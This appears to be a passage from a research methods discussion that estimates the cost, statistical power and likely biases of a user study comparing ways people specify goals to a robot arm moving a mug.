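The study would have 130 users each specify one assigned and one personal goal in each of five formats, which makes 1,300 first attempts. At an average of 1.5 attempts per goal, the robot would need 1,950 runs, which would take 65 hours at two minutes per run, including resets. Each user would spend roughly 100 minutes, for a total of about 217 hours. Reading each of the 650 assigned specifications three times, at 30 seconds per reading, would add 16 hours. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* puts the number of real runs in *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* at close to 2,000.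 A large laboratory could therefore manage this study, but most groups would need a smaller version.

130 users are enough for only one main comparison, which the researchers should choose in advance, such as language against trajectory sketches on the whole intent. The tilt score can detect only larger differences, because only half of the assigned intents require an upright mug, which leaves about 65 first attempts per format. If one format kept the mug upright in half of those attempts, another would have to do so in about 73% for the study to reliably detect a difference. Researchers can use the remaining runs to measure how often the robot keeps the mug upright when the intent doesn't require it.

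Sorting the clips also draws users' attention to the route and the tilt, so they will probably mention both more often than they would at home. The assigned part of the study may therefore overstate how much people convey, especially in language. The personal goals reduce this problem, but their scores depend on rankings that people make afterwards. In Wilde and colleagues' study, 4 of the 31 users made choices that contradicted one another under the researchers' model of preferences.

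Demonstrations remain difficult to compare. A user who guides the arm through the task has already moved the mug, and if the table is unchanged, the robot could succeed by replaying the recording. Moving the notebook before the robot's run would prevent that, but the goal image and the drawn path would then be out of date, while the instruction "next to the notebook" would still be correct. Researchers would have to report results for the unchanged and rearranged tables separately, which would double the number of robot runs.
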